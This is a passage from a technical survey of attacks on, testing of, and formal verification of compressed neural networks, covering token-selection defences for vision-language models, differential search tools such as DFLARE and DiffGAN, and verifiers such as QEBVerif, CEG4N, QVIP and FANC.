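Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to VisionZip's selection. One penalises tokens whose attention scores change under random noise, and the other chooses randomly from a larger group of high-ranking tokens. With 64 tokens on VQA-v2, these raised accuracy under CAGE from 43.0% to 48.4% and 46.6% respectively, still about 20 points below clean accuracy. The researchers say that such defences substantially reduce clean accuracy, but the loss in their table is never more than 1.5 points, so the weak protection is the bigger problem.

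*Less Is More* tests a cruder defence, which removes the image regions that LLaVA ranks highest, in case the attack raised their ranking. This increased the compressed model's accuracy under CAA from 33.7% to 66.9%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%. Using a second model to choose which regions to remove helped little, because the two models often ranked different parts of an image as unimportant. Removing random regions worked about as well.

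Detecting the altered images is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that was 94% accurate on their attacks, but they tuned its threshold on those attacks and warn that it may fail on others. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on FATA, each set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless images. Feature Squeezing, which compares the model's answers before and after simple image changes, caught 2.4% of the attacks, so it flagged attacks less often than harmless images. The best detector, which monitors activity throughout the model, caught 49.7%.

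The most effective defence in these studies is Translation-Consensus Selection, from *Still There, No Longer Seen*. It ranks the tokens in four copies of the image, three of them shifted by seven pixels, and averages the rankings. Important tokens tend to rank highly in several copies, while the ones that CIRA promotes usually do so in only one. The method adds computation in the vision encoder but not in the language model. With VisionZip, it reduced CIRA's compressed-only failures from 18.2% to 3.4%.

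The researchers then gave the attacker the same four shifted copies to optimise against. The failure rate rose to 12.7%. Without the defence, this stronger attack had a failure rate of 17.0%, so the defence prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

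## How can failures of the compressed model alone be searched for or ruled out?

A developer can search for failures that occur only in the compressed model by using just the two models' outputs. One tool found an input on which the models disagreed for every starting image its designers tried, usually within a few dozen attempts. Ruling out such failures requires a mathematical proof, which current methods can produce only for networks much smaller than most deployed ones.

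### Searching with outputs alone

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and looks for different outputs. DIVA is a differential search of this kind that follows gradients, but software for running compressed models often returns only the final probabilities. DFLARE, the tool introduced in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, needs nothing else. It works like this:

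1. Start with an image to which both models give the same label.
2. Apply one random change. The tool can alter some of the pixels, add one of two kinds of noise or blur the image in one of three ways.
3. Run both models on the result, and stop if their labels differ.
4. Otherwise, keep the new image if it scores at least as well as the best one so far, and return to step 2.

The score is

|p_dense − p_comp| / 0.001 + novelty

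where p_dense and p_comp are the probabilities that the models give to their shared top label. Novelty is 1 if the search has not yet seen a similar pair of outputs, and 0 if it has. Suppose the dense model is 90% sure of "cat" and the compressed one 87%. The difference is 0.03, which contributes 30 to the score. If a blurred copy gives 88% and 83%, it contributes 50, so the search continues from the blurred copy.

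Novelty matters little when one image has a clearly larger difference, but it keeps the search from stalling when the differences are nearly equal. Without it, DFLARE's success rate on an 8-bit LeNet-1 fell from 100% to 41%. The tool also learns which kinds of change tend to raise the score and picks those more often. This helped much less, since choosing changes at random took only about 5% more attempts on average.

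The researchers compared DFLARE with DiffChaser, an earlier tool that creates a large pool of altered images and combines the most promising ones. DiffChaser selects for images on which either model gives almost equal scores to different labels. It doesn't measure how much the two models' outputs differ, and it has to run many images through the models in every round.

The comparison covered 21 pairs of models, each made up of an original and a smaller version produced by pruning, quantization or distillation. For each pair, both tools started from 500 images and had three minutes per image. A query means running one image through both models.

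| Compressed model | DFLARE success | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser success | DiffChaser queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit LeNet-5, MNIST | 100% | 117 | 99.7% | 6,041 |
| Pruned VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6 | 99.6% | 2,453 |
| Quantized VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 26 | 80.1% | 2,129 |
| Quantized ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 19 | 21.1% | 1,702 |
| Quantized ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 100% | 34 | 12.0% | 2,030 |

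For all 21 pairs of original and compressed models, DFLARE found an input on which the two models disagreed from every starting image, averaging 25 queries and half a second per image. DiffChaser averaged 3,643 queries and 52 seconds. So many disagreements would have been hard to predict from ordinary test images. For example, one 8-bit ResNet-20 disagreed with its original on only 62 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

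Ordinary attacks may not reveal failures of the compressed model alone. In a preliminary test on three compressed MNIST models, an average of only 18.6 out of 10,000 FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples made the original and compressed models disagree. This isn't true of every network, since about 40% of the PGD examples that Hao and colleagues made on 8-bit ImageNet classifiers fooled only the compressed model.

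### Disagreement is not the same as error

DFLARE stops when the two models' labels differ, which can happen because only the compressed model is wrong, only the dense model is wrong, or both are wrong in different ways. In the published examples, only the compressed model was wrong. For instance, it labelled an image a marimba where the dense model correctly recognised a great white shark. But the researchers don't report how many of the disagreements they found were failures of the compressed model alone.

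DFLARE also has no perturbation budget. Its changes accumulate, and the only limit is that pixel values must stay valid. After enough noise and blur, an image may no longer have a correct label. DFLARE's 100% success rate is therefore not comparable with DIVA's, which counted only small changes that left the dense model's prediction correct. A developer could adapt DFLARE by rejecting changes that exceed a budget and counting a disagreement only when the dense model still gives the starting image's correct label.

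Disagreements between the original and compressed models can help in choosing a compressed version, even when nobody knows which model is right. The researchers made 13 compressed versions of VGG-16 by pruning a different layer in each. Their accuracies ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, too close to be a basis for choosing. But DFLARE needed many more queries to find disagreements when the pruned layer was one of the last, so the researchers recommend those versions. Tests with DiffChaser showed the same trend. However, the number of queries measures how easily noise and blur make two models disagree, and an attack that uses gradients might rank the versions differently.

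The researchers also tried to repair the disagreements without changing the compressed model. They trained a small extra network to predict the dense model's label from the compressed model's probabilities. On average this corrected 33% of the disagreements that DFLARE had found, but it created new ones on 4% of the images where the models had agreed. When they ran DFLARE again on six repaired models, it still found a disagreement from every starting image, though it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. New searches also kept finding new failures after Li and colleagues' fine-tuning.

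DFLARE can explore only variations of the images it is given. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, instead use a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. A genetic algorithm searches for lists whose pictures make two models disagree, and favors pictures that differ from those already found. On eight pairs of image classifiers, DiffGAN found four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier tool, in the same testing time, and more of its images were valid. However, Aghababaeyan and colleagues focused on choosing between models that different teams had developed separately. Such models probably disagree more than a dense model and its compressed copy do, so DiffGAN may find fewer disagreements when it is used to test a compressed copy.

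### A search that finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. On the same models, DiffChaser found no disagreement from about four fifths of its ImageNet starting images, while DFLARE found a disagreement from every one of its own.

The result also depends on how long the search runs. DFLARE succeeded on 77% of images for a quantized PlainNet-20 when it had 15 seconds per image, but on only 11% when it had five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the same search took 0.47 seconds on average, so fewer than one image in ten could have taken more than five seconds. The researchers used more starting images in the timeout test, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

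A developer can't test every possible image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if an attacker may raise or lower each by a single brightness level, there can be as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ altered versions, a number with 375 digits. The developer instead needs an argument that covers all these versions at once.

### The margin condition

The simplest such argument compares how far apart the two models' scores can be with how clearly the dense model prefers its answer. Let fᵢ(x) be the dense model's score for label i on input x, and gᵢ(x) the compressed model's. Suppose that for every label, and for every input within the attacker's budget,

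|gᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ η

Let a be the dense model's top label and j any other label. The compressed model's score for a is at least fₐ(x) − η, and its score for j is at most fⱼ(x) + η. Subtracting gives

gₐ(x) − gⱼ(x) ≥ fₐ(x) − fⱼ(x) − 2η

If the dense model's lead over the runner-up is more than 2η throughout the allowed region, the right-hand side is always positive. The compressed model then also ranks a first, so the two models give the same label everywhere in the region.

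Suppose the dense model scores "dog" at 2.5 and "cat" at 2.0, a lead of 0.5. If η is 0.2, the compressed model's scores can get no closer than 2.3 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat", so it still answers "dog". If η is 0.3, the scores could be 2.2 and 2.3, so "dog" is no longer guaranteed. The compressed model might still answer "dog", because the two errors needn't both take their worst values. For example, if rounding lowers both scores by 0.3, the lead stays at 0.5. Failing the condition therefore doesn't show that there is a failure of the compressed model alone.

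When the condition holds and the shared label is correct, both models are robust on that input, and the developer doesn't need to attack either. But the condition can hold only where the dense model is robust, because the dense model's scores change continuously with the input and its lead shrinks to zero wherever its label changes. This argument therefore can't rule out any failures on input B of the linear example, where some perturbations fool the dense model and another fools only the pruned one.

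### Bounding the difference between the scores

A developer has to find η to use the margin condition. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) bounds the difference between a dense network and a version with quantized weights and activations by following that difference through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose rounding turns a weight of 0.52 into 0.5, and the input x lies between 0 and 1. The dense output lies between 0 and 0.52, and the quantized output between 0 and 0.5. A tool that computes these ranges separately and subtracts the dense range from the quantized one can only bound the difference between −0.52 and 0.5. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is exactly −0.02x, which lies between −0.02 and 0. QEBVerif tracks this smaller range, adds a rounding error of up to half a step for each rounded activation, and passes the result to the next layer.

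The table shows the average width of the range that each method could prove for the predicted digit's score when an attacker may change every pixel of an MNIST image by up to three levels. The value of 2η can't be smaller than this width, so the width is also the smallest lead that the dense model would need.

| Hidden layers | 8-bit, separate ranges | 8-bit, QEBVerif | 4-bit, QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
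| 1 layer of 100 units | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 55.4 | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 32.4 | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 226.1 | 6.2 | 50.3 |

Following the difference directly gives much narrower ranges, but they still widen quickly with depth. The network with three layers of 100 units has wider ranges than the much larger one with two layers of 512. The real differences may be well inside these ranges, because each layer adds some slack to the calculation.

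When the range is too wide to settle a question, QEBVerif writes both networks as a system of equations and gives it to a solver. If the solver finishes, it either finds an input on which the difference exceeds the chosen limit or proves that none exists. On the aircraft network described below and the four smaller MNIST networks, the ranges alone settled 60% of the tasks. Adding the solver raised this to 89%, with an hour allowed for each task.

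For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the score of the predicted label. That isn't enough for the margin condition, because the runner-up label's score might rise by more. A developer would also have to bound the other scores, then prove separately that the dense model's lead stays large enough.

### Choosing the number of bits by counterexample

CEG4N avoids η by checking directly that the two models give the same label. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, look for the fewest bits that pass this check:

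1. A genetic algorithm proposes a number of bits for each layer, using as few as possible while both models agree on a stored list of inputs.
2. A program verifier looks for an input in the allowed regions to which the models give different labels.
3. If it finds one, CEG4N adds this counterexample to the list and returns to the first step. If the verifier proves there is none, CEG4N accepts the proposal.

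Every CEG4N run that finished accepted the first bit widths proposed, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples help find better ones. The largest networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They have five inputs and 300 hidden units, and CEG4N gave their layers between 5 and 14 bits. It also handled MNIST networks with at most 35 units, but only when nearly all the pixels were fixed. It ran out of time when all 784 pixels were free to change.

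CEG4N's proof covers only a region around one sample for each class. A network that classifies iris flowers fell from 93.3% to 83.3% accuracy after CEG4N quantized it, so the two versions must disagree on some inputs. CEG4N also rounds only the weights and biases, so the proof doesn't cover a deployed model that rounds its activations too.

### Verifying the compressed model directly

A developer concerned only with the compressed model's robustness can leave out the dense model and prove that no allowed perturbation changes the compressed model's label. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for networks quantized to several bits. The method translates the network's exact integer arithmetic into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for a perturbed input that changes the label. On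 an MNIST classifier with 890 units, it found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes.

Rounding makes such proofs slow. A dense network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, computes a function made of flat pieces, and a solver can treat each piece as a linear equation. Rounding breaks these pieces into many small steps.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The difficulty therefore isn't only due to immature software. Verifying a dense network that hasn't been quantized is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists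 believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether statements such as "for every x there is a y that makes this formula true" hold, which is known to be this hard. The right y may depend on x, so a solution needs a table with an entry for every combination of values of the "for every" variables, which is 2ᵏ entries for k variables. The proof packs the whole table into a single input number with 2ᵏ bits. The description of the network stays short because the number 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits to write.

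No real network uses numbers with so many bits. The theorem also allows the property being checked to combine individual bits of the outputs, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge most practical properties don't need. The result therefore doesn't show that checking the robustness of an ordinary 8-bit classifier is PSPACE-hard.

In practice, the same researchers made verification hundreds of times faster, mainly by working out in advance which values each unit can take. For a 6-bit MNIST network, they settled all 99 cases in which the attacker could change each pixel by one level, but only 56% of the cases that allowed four levels. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) then made verification about 100 times faster again by replacing the logical formula with whole-number equations, and handled some changes of up to 30 levels.

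These are the largest networks in the experiments. The counts include input pixels, except for CEG4N.

| Method | What it checks | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| CEG4N | Both models give the same label | 300 hidden units |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The quantized model is robust | 890 units |
| QVIP | The quantized model is robust | 894 units |
| QEBVerif with the solver | The difference in one score | 1,818 units |
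| QEBVerif, ranges only | The difference in one score | 4,890 units |

The last network has about 4 million weights, and its ranges were already so wide that QEBVerif could prove only 27 of 150 proposed bounds at 8 bits. AlexNet has 61 million weights.

### Does robustness increase with the number of bits?

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that more bits don't always make a network more robust, so a developer can't verify the version with the fewest bits and assume that the others are robust too. Rounding to a finer grid can shift a number's rounded value up or down, which can move it further from the rounded values of its neighbours. For example, 0.3125 rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two, and to 0.375 with three.

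They built a tiny network in which the number of fractional bits decides whether an attack can succeed. The correct label's score is 4 with one fractional bit, 2 with two and 3 with three, while the attacker can raise the other label's score to at most 2.5, so only the version with two fractional bits can be fooled. The correct label also scores 3 at full precision, so the original network is robust too. For another input, the version with two fractional bits is the only quantized one that resists the attack.

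The same thing happens in trained networks. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) checked the same safety properties at many bit widths, on small networks that classify flowers and vowel sounds. Some properties held at one width and failed at another. The inputs being checked were probably already close to a decision boundary, where a slight change in the network can alter the result.

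On average, though, more bits do seem to improve robustness. QVIP found that extra bits could greatly improve robustness in networks made with quantization-aware training, even when accuracy stayed about the same. In the QEBVerif experiments, an 8-bit network was also more robust than a 4-bit one on 30 MNIST images. A developer can therefore expect an 8-bit version to be more robust than a 4-bit one overall, but particular inputs can be exceptions, so a proof for one version doesn't establish how the other will handle the same input.

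Giacobbe and colleagues also found that ignoring the rounding leads to errors. A verifier designed for dense networks gave wrong results for the quantized versions of their MNIST classifier, more often as the number of bits fell. A gradient-based attack also gave wrong results, because it missed some inputs that fool the quantized network.

### Reusing proofs across compressed versions

A developer with many compressed versions would have to run a verifier on each. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) saves some of this work by reusing parts of the dense model's proof.

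The tool FANC works with verifiers that track the range of values each unit can take. In one example, the input x₁ lies between 0 and 0.1, x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and a hidden unit computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, so its value must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. FANC widens the ranges at a hidden layer as far as it can while the verifier can still prove that the rest of the network gives the right label. The widened ranges form a template.

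If compression changes the first weight from 5 to 4, the unit's range becomes 1.5 to 2.4. FANC adjusts the template so it is valid for the later layers of the compressed network. It then runs the verifier on the compressed network only up to the hidden layer. If all the ranges there fit inside the template, the proof is complete; otherwise, the verifier continues as usual.

FANC uses the similarity between the two models more safely than the transfer test does, because it still checks the compressed network's own weights. If compression has changed the network too much, the developer loses time but doesn't get a false guarantee.

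FANC makes verification modestly faster. Ugare and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. On quantized versions, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, the verifier it builds on, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On pruned versions, the median was 1.48 times.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2024) applies the same idea to a different kind of guarantee. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If one label wins by a large enough majority, then no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, barring a small chance that the noisy copies were unrepresentative. Reusing the original model's certificate means that a quantized or pruned version needs fewer new samples, which made certification up to 4.1 times faster. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply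 when a phone runs the compressed model once per image.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) introduced FastCert, which automatically selects where in the network to place templates and uses none when they are unlikely to save time. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template-based method.
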